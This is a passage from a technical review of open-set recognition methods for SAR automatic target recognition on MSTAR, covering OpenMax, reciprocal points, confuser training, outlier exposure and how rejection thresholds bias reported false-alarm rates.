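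Their network was trained on eight vehicles, and the 2S1 and BMP2 were the unknowns. In one worked example, a chip scored 22.38 for the BTR70 and was very close to that class's mean, so OpenMax left the score unchanged. But the chip was far from the means of the other seven classes, so OpenMax reduced their scores, which gave "unknown" a score of 14.24. The BTR70 still won comfortably, but with slightly different scores it could have lost even though the chip closely matched its class.

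Suppose a chip lies exactly at the tank mean, and an eight-class network scores it 12 for tank and 5 for each other class. If α is 8, the rank weights of the other seven classes add up to 3.5, so "unknown" gets 3.5 × 5 = 17.5. That is more than the 12 for tank, so OpenMax rejects a typical tank. Giusti and colleagues expect this error in networks that produce no negative scores.

Negative scores cause the opposite error. Suppose a van scores 9 for tank and −10 for each of the other seven classes, and is far from every class mean. OpenMax correctly cuts the tank score to 0, but the "unknown" score is 9 − 3.5 × 10 = −26. The last step therefore labels the van a tank, with a probability of 0.71, even though the distance test found it to be an outlier for every class.

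The limit on open space risk that Bendale and Boult proved for OpenMax evidently fails when OpenMax revises large negative scores, as in this example. If all eight scores were ten times as large, the chip would lie even further from the training data. The tank's revised score would still be 0, but the runner-up's would be −12.5 and the score for "unknown" would be −260, so the system would accept the chip as a tank with near certainty.

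Setting α to 2 would fix both examples. The typical tank would keep its score of 12 against an "unknown" score of 2.5, and the van would score 4 for "unknown" and 0 for tank. But the best α depends on the network and the number of classes, and Giusti and colleagues object that choosing it requires prior knowledge. They consider the number of distances used in the Weibull fit the most critical setting. Their BTR70 class had only 41 training chips, so keeping the 20 largest distances, as Bendale and Boult did, would treat nearly half the class as extreme. ImageNet has 1,000 or more images per category, so 20 is at most 2% of a category.

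Their alternative uses all the distances instead of the largest few, shifts the scores so that none is negative, and accounts for similarities between the known classes. The average M548 cargo carrier in their data scored 29.3 for its own class and 18.1 for the M35 truck. Ordinary OpenMax treats most of that 18.1 as support for "unknown", because the chip is far from the M35's mean. The revised method compares a chip's resemblance to other classes with what is normal for its own class, so an M548 that looks somewhat like an M35 should count as typical. These changes address the arithmetic, but an unknown vehicle with the same pattern of scores as an M548 would also look typical.

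### Reciprocal points

The methods so far mostly work with an already trained network. Reciprocal-point learning changes the training to leave room in feature space for vehicles the network has never seen. For each class k, the classifier learns a reciprocal point P_k that represents everything *outside* the class. A tank should end up far from the reciprocal point of the tank class, so a larger distance means a better match.

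In the version that Xiao and colleagues applied to MSTAR, the distance for m features is

d(x, P_k) = (1/m) ‖f(x) − P_k‖² − f(x) · P_k.

The second part increases d for features that point away from P_k. Softmax turns the distances into class probabilities, and training pushes each known class away from its own reciprocal point. A penalty applies if the squared distance, the first part of the formula, exceeds a learned limit R, because the known classes could otherwise move outwards indefinitely. At test time the network picks the class with the largest d, but rejects the chip if that d is below R.

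Suppose there are two features, P_tank is (−1, 0) and R is 5. A tank with features (2, 0) has d = 9/2 + 2 = 6.5, so the network accepts it. An unfamiliar object that barely activates the features, at (0.1, 0), has d = 0.7, so the network rejects it. An unlisted tank at (1.9, 0.2) has d = 6.1, so the network also accepts it.

The method therefore works if unknown vehicles produce weak or mixed features that fall near the middle of the space. Training can encourage this only indirectly, since it involves no unknown vehicles. Training also keeps the squared distance of known targets below R, while the test requires the full d to be at least R, so a target within the training limit can pass only if the second part of the formula raises d to at least R. Anyone reusing the method should check how many known targets it rejects at this threshold.

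### How the methods compare on MSTAR

Xiao and colleagues compared reciprocal points with three other methods on the seven-type MSTAR split, which has the BMP2, BTR70 and T72 as unknowns. Their own network also had "scattering kernels", large first-layer filters shaped like the radar echoes of simple reflectors. CBC, the method of Safaei and colleagues, adds a yes-or-no classifier for each class. All figures are percentages, and precision, recall and F1 are averages over classes.

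| Method | Accuracy | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering kernels with reciprocal points | 88.98 | 89.64 | 91.08 | 88.75 |
| CBC | 86.75 | 87.05 | 89.16 | 85.82 |
| Maximum logit | 86.65 | 86.32 | 84.72 | 87.78 |
| OpenMax | 73.73 | 74.14 | 85.73 | 72.65 |

OpenMax's accuracy is below the 76% that a classifier would score by naming every known target correctly and rejecting nothing. Giusti and colleagues' analysis may explain this, but so could bad settings or a weaker underlying classifier. Maximum logit is a one-line rule that needs no added training, and it came within 2.4 points of the best method. Xiao and colleagues ran each experiment three times but give no measure of spread, so it is hard to tell how much of the best method's lead would remain if the experiments were repeated.

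The gain also can't be credited to reciprocal points alone. Xiao and colleagues report 70.13% accuracy for a basic network and 88.98% for the full method, which seems to have changed both the filters and the training objective. A fair test would make one change at a time and compare the results at the same false-rejection rate.

None of these scores measures how many unknown vehicles the system accepts. If accuracy is the plain share of correct decisions, 88.98% on 2,425 chips means about 267 errors. With 587 unknown chips, Pfa could be anywhere from 0%, if every error was on a known vehicle, to 45%, if every error was an accepted unknown.

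Tests under clean conditions can also hide errors on known targets. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JointHRRP-Net*, make this criticism of open-set research on radar range profiles, which record the echo along a single line instead of forming an image. In their plots, strong jamming scatters the features of known targets and makes the classes overlap. A distance threshold set on clean data would probably reject many of these targets as unknown. Tests of image-based systems should therefore include both confusers and degraded images of known targets.

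### Unknowns that closely resemble a known class

The unlisted tank in the OpenMax example passes because it resembles a known class, and changing the formula may not help. Confidence scores measure how clearly the top class outscores the others, and a classifier can favor "T72" over truck and howitzer as strongly for a T62 as for a real T72. Distance scores measure how close a chip is to the training data, and a T62 may be very close.

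Training can make this worse. A network trained to distinguish a T72 from a truck can do so without encoding the details that separate one tank from another. If it discards those details, the T62 and the T72 end up with almost the same features, and no rule based on those features can recover the difference.

If the feature distributions of the T62 and the T72 overlap by 80%, Pd on the T72 can exceed Pfa on the T62 by at most 20 percentage points for any rule based on those features. A rule that accepts 95% of T72s must therefore accept at least 75% of T62s, whether it uses softmax, energy, Mahalanobis distance or OpenMax.

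Tightening the threshold rejects unusual real targets along with the lookalikes. In the SAIP test, a stricter threshold would have accepted fewer HMMWV images but rejected at least as many images of the T72 with fuel drums.

*Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* examines the problem on photographs of birds, aircraft and ImageNet objects. On the aircraft, the system correctly named and accepted 50% of known types with a stronger network, up from 10% with an older one. But it also accepted 87% of the unknown aircraft that had a softmax confidence of at least 0.9, up from 48%.

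The paper's own method, EGUR-A, tests whether there is enough evidence to assign an image to its *predicted* class. It checks how near the image is to training images of that class, whether any other class is almost as near, how many of the closest training images belong to the predicted class, and whether that class's mean is clearly the nearest. The worst of these results sets a "local" risk, so a good result on one check can't make up for failing another. EGUR-A then combines this risk with a measure of how far the image's features lie outside the space that the known images span.

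The table compares it with other scores, with every threshold set to reject the same share of known images. The first figure in each cell is the share of all unknown images accepted, and the second is the share accepted among unknowns with a confidence of at least 0.9. ViM is an existing score that also measures how far features lie outside the known space.

| Rule | Birds (41% of knowns rejected) | Aircraft (70% rejected) | ImageNet (24% rejected) |
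|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 9.7% / 26.1% | 11.6% / 32.6% | 24.1% / 84.7% |
| Maximum logit | 13.7% / 33.1% | 18.3% / 47.2% | 13.9% / 44.7% |
| Energy | 14.7% / 33.3% | 18.5% / 46.6% | 13.9% / 44.1% |
| ViM | 12.9% / 24.6% | 7.8% / 9.7% | 11.6% / 36.0% |
| EGUR-A | 11.6% / 19.8% | 8.8% / 7.1% | 12.7% / 33.6% |

EGUR-A accepts the fewest unknowns with high confidence on all three sets, but it never accepts the fewest overall. Plain softmax accepts the fewest overall on the birds, and ViM does on the other two sets. Confident errors matter most if people review the low-confidence cases, but the overall rate matters more if the system treats every accepted object alike.

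EGUR-A achieved its seemingly excellent result on aircraft by rejecting 70% of the known aircraft, which would make most target classifiers useless. On ImageNet, it rejected a more tolerable 24% of known images but still accepted a third of the confident unknowns.

The claim that the method needs no unknown examples also deserves some caution. The method sets the balance between the two kinds of evidence using only known images, but then applies a fixed correction. The paper justifies this correction partly by showing that the uncorrected setting does worse on unknown aircraft. A test on car photographs also supports the rule, but one extra dataset is limited evidence for a radar application.

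According to the paper, EGUR-A cannot separate unknowns whose features fully overlap with those of a known class. Better separation requires different features, perhaps from a finer-resolution sensor, several views of the same object, or a network trained to detect the details that distinguish similar vehicles. A tester can check for overlap by plotting the scores of the closest unlisted vehicle beside those of the target it resembles. If the two distributions nearly coincide under several rules, the features are probably at fault, and another rule is unlikely to help.

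## Training with examples of confusers

When an unlisted tank has almost the same features as a known one, a developer can try to distinguish them by training the classifier on vehicles that are not targets. Each vehicle type used this way becomes an in-library confuser. This training is most useful if it also helps the classifier reject types it was not trained on.

### Confuser models in a template matcher

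An ordinary template matcher compares an image chip only with targets. In *A demonstration of the confuser and likelihood modeling benefits for target detection*, Zelnio, Ross and Bryant (2005) added a library of confuser models to a mean-squared-error matcher and tested it on MSTAR.

Let e_T be the chip's error against the best target model and e_C its error against the best confuser model. A target-only system accepts the chip if e_T is small. A simple system that uses both errors accepts the chip if e_C − e_T is large. The invented errors below show how the two rules differ.

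| Chip | e_T | e_C | e_C − e_T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tank, clear image | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Tank, unusual load | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| New type of truck | 0.25 | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| Unlisted tank | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Object unlike any model | 0.90 | 1.20 | 0.30 |

A new truck may match a stored tank model with a smaller error than a tank carrying an unusual load does. A target-only system that accepts the tank must then also accept the truck. A system that also stores trucks can compare each vehicle's error against the stored tank with its error against a stored truck. This separates the two vehicles even if the library has no model of the new truck, because that truck resembles a stored truck more than a stored tank. A poor image raises both errors, so comparing them also cancels some of its effect.

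Zelnio and colleagues also modelled the likelihood of each match score for targets and for confusers. This turns the errors into a confidence:

P(target | errors) = π p(errors | target) / [π p(errors | target) + (1 − π) p(errors | confuser)],

where π is the expected share of targets. If half the objects are targets and a pair of errors is four times as common among targets as among confusers, the confidence is 0.8. A small e_T alone can't give this number, because it doesn't show how often a confuser would match equally well.

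Confuser models raised AUROC from 0.88 to 0.94. Together with the likelihood models, they cut the root-mean-square error of the system's confidence from 0.27 to 0.09. For out-of-library confusers, the two kinds of model together raised Pd from 0.40 to 0.65 at a Pfa of 0.1, and lowered Pfa from 0.50 to 0.35 at a Pd of 0.9. These last gains do not show how much the confuser models contributed on their own.

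The benefit clearly extended to new types, but a large error remained. At the threshold that keeps 90 of 100 targets, the improved system still accepts 35 of 100 out-of-library confusers. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the two improved operating points both correspond to an AUROC of about 0.88 for out-of-library confusers, well below the 0.94 reported for confuser models. All the images come from MSTAR, so the new types were imaged by the same radar as the stored ones.

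The last two rows of the table show how such errors might arise. The unlisted tank is close to a stored tank and far from every stored truck, so it does as well in the comparison as a real target. The object unlike any model also passes, because it is slightly closer to a tank than to a truck. An upper limit on e_T would reject that object but not the unlisted tank.

### Tuning a filter with confusers

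Confuser images can also help a developer choose a setting without being added to the classifier's library. A correlation filter produces a peak where a chip matches it. The minimum noise and correlation energy (MINACE) filter combines several images of one vehicle, so one filter covers a range of headings. In the usual design, a low value of its parameter c emphasizes fine detail over coarse detail, which helps the filter reject other vehicles but makes it less tolerant of changes in the target. A high c has the opposite effect.

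Patnaik and Casasent (2005), in *MINACE filter classification algorithms for ATR using MSTAR data*, built filters from target images and chose the parameter c for each filter automatically, with the help of a validation set of confuser and clutter images. The test had three target classes, including variants of the vehicles, and two confusers.

Tuning a single number per filter should overfit to particular confusers less than training a network on them would, because one number can't store the shape of a bulldozer. Its potential benefit is also smaller, since it can only shift the balance between kinds of detail that the filter already uses. If the same two confusers were used for both validation and testing, the false-alarm rate would be weak evidence of how well the filters would reject a third.

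In their later paper, *SAR classification and confuser and clutter rejection tests on MSTAR ten-class data* (2007), Patnaik and Casasent kept all confuser and clutter images out of both training and validation. This makes the rejection test cleaner. But the number of target classes also changed, so we can't tell from comparing the two papers' results how much using confuser images helped.

### The entropic open-set and Objectosphere losses

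A neural network can make fuller use of confusers because training on them changes its features. Training works by reducing a loss, a number that is high when the output is wrong. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018), in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, proposed two losses that treat known objects and examples of unknown ones differently. If S_c(x) is the softmax output for class c, and there are C known classes, the entropic open-set loss is

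J_E(x) = −ln S_c(x) for a target of class c

J_E(x) = −(1/C) Σ_c ln S_c(x) for a confuser.

For a target, this is the ordinary training loss, which falls as the output for the right class rises. For a confuser, the loss is lowest when every class gets the same output, 1/C. The delivery van with logits of 2, −4 and −5 has a softmax output of 0.997 for tank, and its loss as a confuser is 4.34, compared with ln 3, or 1.10, for equal outputs. Training therefore lowers the van's tank logit and raises the other two, each in proportion to the difference between its output and 1/3. After training, a threshold on the top softmax output should reject the van.

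Equal outputs do not guarantee weak features. A confuser can activate many features strongly and still get equal logits if their effects on the classes happen to balance, and a small change in the image might then upset the balance. The Objectosphere loss therefore also controls the length of the feature vector F(x) that feeds the last layer:

J_R(x) = J_E(x) + λ max(ξ − ‖F(x)‖, 0)² for a target

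J_R(x) = J_E(x) + λ ‖F(x)‖² for a confuser.

The developer chooses the minimum feature-vector length ξ for targets and the penalty weight λ. With ξ at 50, a target with a vector of length 30 has a penalty of 400λ, and one of length 60 has none. A confuser of length 10 has a penalty of 100λ, which falls to zero only at zero length. Training therefore produces long feature vectors for targets and short ones for the training confusers. Dhamija and colleagues prove that zero length is the unique best solution for a confuser if the last layer has no constant terms. With constant terms, a zero vector could still give one class a higher score than the others. At test time, the score can be the softmax output multiplied by the feature length.

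In an experiment on handwritten digits, an ordinary network's feature vectors had an average length of 32 for unknown characters and 95 for digits. These averages were 1.5 and 50 with the entropic loss, and 2.2 and 77 with the Objectosphere loss. Most of the shrinkage for unknown characters therefore came from spreading the softmax outputs, which the entropic loss does without explicitly penalizing length.

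### What carried over in the image tests

Dhamija and colleagues compared both losses with a network trained without unknowns and with one with an extra "background" class for them. Their false-positive rate is Pfa, the share of unknowns accepted. The table gives the percentage of known images that each network accepted and named correctly at a Pfa of 1%. The training unknowns were handwritten letters for the digit networks and half of the class groups in the CIFAR-100 collection for the photograph networks, which were trained to recognize the ten classes of the related CIFAR-10 collection.

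| Known classes and test unknowns | Test unknowns like training unknowns? | No training unknowns | Background class | Entropic loss | Objectosphere loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits; Devanagari characters | Yes, both handwritten | 8 | 75 | 96 | 97 |
| Digits; letters in printed typefaces | Yes, both letters | 50 | 91 | 95 | 96 |
| Digits; photographs | No | 93 | 97 | 98 | 98 |
| Photographs; other half of CIFAR-100 | Yes, same collection | 23 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
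| Photographs; house numbers | No | 46 | 48 | 43 | 51 |

The very strong result in the top row deserves the most caution. A network that learns to reject handwritten letters is likely to reject characters from another script too, since both consist of pen strokes that don't form digits. The CIFAR-100 row is closer to a vehicle test because its training and test unknowns are different kinds of object photographed in similar ways. In that row, the best method in the table accepts and names only 36% of known images at a Pfa of 1%. Multiplying by feature length raised this to 43%.

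Training on unknowns can also make rejection worse. On house numbers, the entropic loss lowered correct naming from 46% to 43%, although it had helped on the other half of CIFAR-100. The background class improved on the network trained without unknowns in every row, and at a Pfa of 10% it beat the entropic loss on both photograph tests. The digit tests therefore give much stronger support than the photograph tests to the claim that a background class is too restrictive because it forces all unknowns into one region of feature space.

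Dhamija and colleagues swapped the roles of the unknowns in the digit experiment. Training with letters protected the network against photographs, but not the reverse. Photographs differ from digits in so many ways that a network can reject them without learning exactly what makes a digit, while letters force it to draw a tighter boundary. By the same reasoning, a tank classifier will probably gain more from training with other tracked vehicles than with trees, although the house-number result shows that training with unknowns similar to the targets doesn't always protect against less similar ones.

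Flynn and colleagues used the Objectosphere loss on radar data with in-library and out-of-library confusers. They ran no version without training confusers, so their experiment can't show how much those confusers helped.

### Outlier exposure on radar images

Outlier exposure uses a large pool of unrelated images in place of selected confusers. Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments*, had already applied it to radar target recognition when Inkawhich combined it with very small labelled training sets. The later work minimizes

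average of −ln S_y(x) over labelled targets + λ × average of −(1/C) Σ_c ln S_c(x) over outliers,

where y is the target's true class and λ is 0.5. Apart from this weight, it is the entropic open-set loss under another name. The difference lies in the source of the unknowns: here they are the unlabelled radar chips, mostly of ships, that had already trained the feature network. Using them again cost no extra data collection, and Inkawhich calls the method nearly a "free-lunch".

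In the AUROC results given earlier, the benefit was large when the test unknowns were simulated vehicles, noise or handwritten digits, but small when they were held-out MSTAR vehicles. Across all five training sizes, the gain on held-out MSTAR vehicles ranged from 0.019 to 0.060. Inkawhich describes the advantage over basic training as large in all cases, but that description fits the simulated vehicles, noise and digits far better than the real held-out vehicles.

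Some of the gain on simulated vehicles may come from traits that simulations share. Besides ships, the outlier pool includes the simulated civilian vehicles of *CV Domes*. The test vehicles came from a different simulator, so they were new to the classifier, but both sets contain simulated radar images of land vehicles. Retraining without the *CV Domes* chips would show how much of the gain comes from these shared traits. The gain on held-out MSTAR types doesn't have this problem, but it is by far the smallest.

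The gain may be small partly because the feature network was fixed before the classifier learned which vehicles were targets. Outlier exposure changed only the two layers on top, which can't add details missing from the features. Also, most of the outliers were ships, which a classifier can reject without learning much about tanks.

Outlier exposure lowered accuracy slightly in the test at a 30° depression angle with four known types and 25 chips of each, from 82.0% with basic training to 81.0%. With all ten types at the usual angle and a different pretraining method, it lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 90.7%. With only five chips per type, however, it raised accuracy slightly. A tester should therefore compare both versions using the amount of labelled data the system will have.

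### Generated unknowns

A developer without confuser images can make artificial ones, called pseudo-unknowns, from the known classes. Every real confuser then remains out-of-library, which makes a later test easier to interpret.

One recipe mixes the features of chips from two different known classes:

f_new = a f_i + (1 − a) f_j, with a between 0 and 1.

The developer mixes the features of two known classes, labels the mixture "unknown", and trains the classifier on it alongside real targets. If a T72 has features (4, 0) and a truck has (0, 4), an equal mixture is (2, 2). Training on many such points teaches the classifier to assign "unknown" to the region between the classes, where an unfamiliar vehicle that partly resembles both might fall.

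Mixing can't cover the other sides of a class, because every mixture lies on the line between two known chips and therefore within the region that the known chips enclose. An unlisted tank at (4.3, 0.2) would be outside that region and close to the T72, so the mixtures would do little to make the classifier reject it. Mixtures can also overlap a real class. If a third known vehicle has features near (2, 2), the training data will label the area around it both "known" and "unknown", and the classifier may reject real targets.

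Developers can reduce that conflict by first training the network to gather each known class into a tight cluster. This leaves more space between clusters for the artificial unknowns, but it can also cause more errors on the known classes. Developers can also train two networks with shared weights, one on the known classes alone and one on the known classes plus "unknown", so that learning to reject unknowns does not erase what was learned about the targets. Neither step adds information about real vehicles outside the known classes.

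Generative networks can create whole chips instead of features. *Threshold-free Adaptive Open-set Classifier for SAR Target Recognition* cites one such design for radar, by Ma and colleagues. In the standard form, a generator produces images while a second network tries to distinguish them from real ones. To serve as unknowns, the generated chips must differ from known targets, but not so much that they are as easy to reject as noise. A developer can confirm that the generator achieves this only by testing on real vehicles left out of training.

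### The threshold hidden in an "unknown" class

*Threshold-free Adaptive Open-set Classifier for SAR Target Recognition* criticizes earlier radar methods for depending on a threshold that someone must set in advance. A common way to remove the visible threshold is to add a class for unknowns. The network then has K + 1 outputs, and it rejects a chip when the logit for "unknown", l_u, is higher than all the others. This is the same as rejecting the chip if

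max_k l_k − l_u < 0.

The left side is a rejection score with a threshold of zero. Training now sets the boundary through the network's weights, so its position depends on the developer's choices about the unknown examples.

The number of examples is one such choice. Suppose chips with a certain appearance are three times as common among tanks as among the training unknowns. A well-fitted classifier trained on 300 chips of each class gives these chips 3-to-1 odds of being tanks, so it accepts them. If the developer adds 900 more unknowns of the same kinds, the odds become 3 to 4, and the classifier rejects these chips. Pd and Pfa both fall, even though the tanks and confusers are the same as before.

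Adding an "unknown" class also doesn't prevent the classifier from assigning known labels far from the training data. The "unknown" logit is usually a weighted sum of features, like the other logits, and in some directions in feature space a tank's logit will rise faster. A chip with extreme features can therefore still get a confident tank label.

A tester can usually adjust the network's built-in threshold by adding a constant to l_u. Counting the errors for many constants gives a ROC curve, which allows a fair comparison with methods that have an explicit threshold. A comparison at the built-in threshold alone may only show that one network rejects more vehicles.

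### Sources of training unknowns

Sisti and Bennette (2022) compare ways of obtaining unknown examples for training on overhead and radar images in *Open-set recognition for automatic target recognition*. They start from the premise that a ready-made feature space suited to rejecting unknowns is hard to find, so a network often has to learn one, and out-of-distribution examples can help. The choice of examples affects which differences the network learns.

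When confuser vehicles are imaged by the same radar, at the same site and from the same angles as the targets, a network can use little except the vehicles themselves to tell them apart. These images are therefore the best training data for separating one vehicle from another, and Zelnio and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the benefit extends to types not seen in training. Their lack of variety is a limitation, because a network trained on hundreds of chips of one bulldozer could learn to reject that bulldozer without learning to reject tractors. Five types with 50 chips each would probably teach it more than one type with 250.

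Unrelated radar images are plentiful, but a network can learn to reject them using cues that have nothing to do with vehicles. Ships usually appear against water, for instance, and a network that rejects them because of the water learns nothing about trucks in a field. Inkawhich's results are consistent with this concern because the gain on held-out vehicles was small, but they don't prove that background was the cause. Such images are still useful for preventing gross failures, such as labeling noise with high confidence.

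*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Learning from the Deployment Environment* (Inkawhich, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explores another option, which is to train on images from the place where the system will operate. These images have the right ground and the right mix of local vehicles. But unlabelled images may contain real targets, and training on those as unknowns would teach the network to reject them. Someone has to remove the targets first or use a method that tolerates them. A test on the same local vehicles would also be an in-library test, so it would be weak evidence of how the system would perform at the next site.

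Simulation can supply training images of vehicles that no one has imaged, including close relatives of a target. If every confuser in training is simulated and every target image is real, however, the network can learn to separate them by whether the image is simulated, and it will then mistake real confusers for targets. Including simulated images of the targets makes this shortcut much less useful. The final test still needs measured confusers, because simulated ones may share artifacts with the training images.

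Generated samples need no new data and can fill gaps between known classes. They are the weakest source of examples for close lookalikes because they are made entirely from images of the targets, which don't show how a particular unlisted vehicle differs from those targets.

These sources can be combined. A sensible mixture for a tank classifier would include several types of real tracked and wheeled vehicles as hard cases and a broad pool of other radar images as easy ones. The proportions matter because easy examples can dominate the loss. If 90% of the unknowns are ships, the average loss over outliers mostly measures how well the network handles ships.

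### Measuring what carries over

A tester can measure the transfer directly by training three versions of the classifier and setting each to the same Pd. For a particular confuser, such as a truck, let

- A be its Pfa when training includes no confusers
- B be its Pfa when training includes other confusers but not this truck
- C be its Pfa when training includes this truck as well.

Then, if A is greater than C,

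share of the benefit that carries over = (A − B) / (A − C).

Suppose A is 50%, B is 35% and C is 10%. Training on the truck itself lowers the false-alarm rate by 40 percentage points, and training on other vehicles lowers it by 15, so 37.5% of the benefit carries over. A developer who reported only C would understate the false-alarm rate on a new truck by a factor of 3.5. A negative percentage would mean that training on the other confusers had made the system worse at rejecting the truck, as happened with the entropic loss on house numbers.

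Repeating the calculation with each type of confuser left out in turn shows which types the others do not cover. All examples of a type must be left out together. The chips of C's truck used for testing must also differ from those used for training, and should preferably come from a second example of the truck.

The AdaptSAPS division of MSTAR has only two confusers to rotate between training and testing, the D7 bulldozer and the ZIL131 truck. A classifier could train on one and be tested on the other, then the reverse, but two results are too few to support a general claim about new vehicles. A tester can add to the rotation by treating some combat vehicles as confusers, but the test then measures whether the system rejects armoured vehicles that aren't on its target list.

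Dhamija and colleagues propose a similar split for choosing λ and ξ, using half of the background classes for training and the rest for checking. The final false-alarm test still needs vehicle types that were used in neither the training nor these checks.

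## Setting the threshold and scoring the result

A rejection score needs a threshold to produce a decision, and the images used to choose it can bias a test just as training images can. A developer can set the threshold using known targets alone, unknowns set aside for validation, or the unknowns in the final test.

### Thresholds from known targets

A developer who has only known targets scores a set of them and places the threshold so that a chosen share, often 5%, is rejected. This fixes the false-rejection rate but does not control the probability of false alarm (Pfa), which depends on the scores of unknown vehicles.

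Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, show how widely Pfa can vary under such a rule. They trained a network on five MSTAR types (the 2S1, BMP2, BRDM2, BTR60 and BTR70), using a quarter of the available training chips, and treated the other five types as unknown. Then they swapped the two groups. They set each class's threshold at the largest Mahalanobis distance among its training chips, and the system rejected a chip if its distance exceeded the threshold for every class. Before the swap, Pd (the share of known targets accepted) was 85.3% and Pfa (the share of unknowns accepted) was 20.4%. After the swap, Pd was 85.9% and Pfa was 91.1%.

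The amount of training data also had a large effect. The table gives results for the original grouping.

| Training chips used | AUROC | Known targets accepted | Unknowns accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.929 | 98.7% | 91.4% |
| 50% | 0.922 | 98.4% | 74.4% |
| 25% | 0.910 | 85.3% | 20.4% |
| 10% | 0.849 | 1.9% | 0% |
| 5% | 0.799 | 0.7% | 0% |

With all the data, the system accepted nearly every unknown, and with a tenth of it, the system rejected nearly every real target. The likely cause is that the thresholds came from the training chips themselves. When there are few of them, a network and its distance measure fit them so closely that new images of the same vehicles look far away. When there are many, a single odd chip can push the largest distance too high. A developer should therefore set the threshold on target images that the network has not trained on, and at a percentile instead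 of the maximum. (The test set lists 573 chips of the 2S1, which equals the usual 299 training chips plus the usual 274 test chips, so it probably contains some training images too.)

Misclassified images of known classes can also stand in for unknowns when setting the threshold. In experiments on photographs, *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) found that the best threshold for catching misclassified images was always stricter than the best one for catching unknowns, so a threshold set this way is cautious. But an MSTAR classifier with 99% accuracy misclassifies only about 32 of 3,203 test chips, which is too few to set a threshold precisely.

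### Thresholds from unknowns

Validation unknowns at least show the developer what scores some non-targets receive. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, recommend using three data sets: known images, one group of unknowns for choosing the threshold, and a different group for counting the errors. They ran this test on 308 combinations of image collections and found that the usual test, which uses the same collection of unknowns for both purposes, gave overly optimistic results. With three data sets, the accuracy of the methods of the time fell close to chance as the photographs became larger and more realistic.

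In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) set thresholds in all three ways for the same detectors. The table shows their results for ODIN, a detector based on softmax confidence, with the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the known images and CIFAR-100 as the source of validation unknowns. For the last row, they chose a separate threshold for each group of test unknowns, at the point where the two error rates are equal.

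| Source of the threshold | Known images rejected | Tiny ImageNet photographs accepted | House numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known images only | 5.0% | 4.3% | 50.9% |
| Validation unknowns | 19.6% | 0.5% | 17.0% |
| Test unknowns | 4.7% or 18.5% | 4.7% | 18.5% |

The system in the last row can't be built, because choosing its threshold would require knowing in advance which group an object came from. On house numbers, the validation threshold happened to do about as well as the threshold tuned to them. On Tiny ImageNet, it was far stricter than necessary and rejected about four times as many known images as the tuned threshold did.

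Tuning the threshold to the test unknowns makes the errors look smaller because the threshold is fitted to those particular images. If a tester picks the threshold that maximizes Pd − Pfa on the test set, it also minimizes the sum of the false-rejection rate and Pfa on those images. A threshold chosen beforehand can at best match that sum, and most will exceed it.

Suppose higher scores mean more target-like, and scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 3 for tanks and 0 for trucks. The best threshold is 1.5, which rejects 6.7% of tanks and accepts 6.7% of trucks. If a new type of vehicle appears with an average score of 1.5 and the same spread, the system accepts 50% of its images. A tester who instead tuned the threshold to the new type would move it to 2.25 and report a Pfa of 22.7%, less than half the rate of the system in use.

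The choice of threshold also affects comparisons between methods. In *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) compared their method with five others on MSTAR. They set the other methods' thresholds at 0.20, 0.50, 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.28, but do not describe how they chose these values. OpenMax accepted 20.7% of unknowns and the new method 0.4%, but with one threshold per method it is hard to tell how much of this gap is due to the settings. The known types were the BMP2, BTR70 and T72, and the other seven were unknown. This is the reverse of the seven-type split, so differences between the Huntsville and Eglin backgrounds may also have made rejection easier.

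### An ensemble of 25 networks

Flynn and colleagues tested whether combining many networks trained on simulated radar images could make up for a shortage of measured ones. Their data set, SAMPLE+, adds MSTAR vehicles to a collection of matched simulated and measured images. Ten of its vehicle types were mission targets, three were in-library confusers and the rest were out-of-library confusers. They trained the networks on simulated images of the mission targets and in-library confusers, plus 0, 50, 100, 150, 200 or 250 measured images of the same types. For each amount, they trained 25 networks that differed only in their random starting weights, then tested them on all the remaining measured images.

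The networks in the ensemble were trained with the Objectosphere loss. The rejection score was the length of the feature vector, averaged over the networks. One version of the ensemble classified targets by averaging the networks' outputs, and another did so by passing the outputs through a small additional network.

| Networks | Measured training images | AUROC | Accuracy on mission targets alone | Overall accuracy with threshold |
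|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.823 | 43.2% | 41.2% |
| 25, averaged | 0 | 0.797 | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| 25, additional network | 0 | 0.813 | 32.5% | 39.4% |
| 1 | 250 | 0.912 | 86.2% | 71.0% |
| 25, averaged | 250 | 0.952 | 92.2% | 74.0% |
| 25, additional network | 250 | 0.951 | 91.8% | 76.3% |

Flynn and colleagues write that ensembling improved AUROC for every amount of measured data, but in their table, AUROC fell with ensembling from 0.823 to 0.797 for networks trained without measured images. The single network in the table may have scored unusually well by chance. However, accuracy on mission targets also fell, so the table gives no reason to expect ensembling to help when all the training images are simulated.

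With 250 measured images, the averaged ensemble clearly improved on a single network. Its closed-set accuracy was 92%, calculated without confusers or a threshold. In use, the system would also reject some mission targets and accept some confusers, and counting these errors lowers accuracy to 74%. Flynn and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to confusers that the system mistook for two of the mission targets.

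They set the threshold where the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate (Pd − Pfa) is highest. Their text says "ratio", but the formula uses the difference. They read the threshold off the ROC curve and describe no separate images for choosing it. It could have come from the validation set, which was a small part of the training data, but it more probably came from the test images, including the out-of-library confusers. In that case, the results are likely to be too optimistic for a new type of vehicle.

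The published numbers allow a partial check. If the highest value of Pd − Pfa on a ROC curve is J, the curve can never rise above the line Pd = Pfa + J, so AUROC can be at most 1 − (1 − J)²/2. Rearranging this gives

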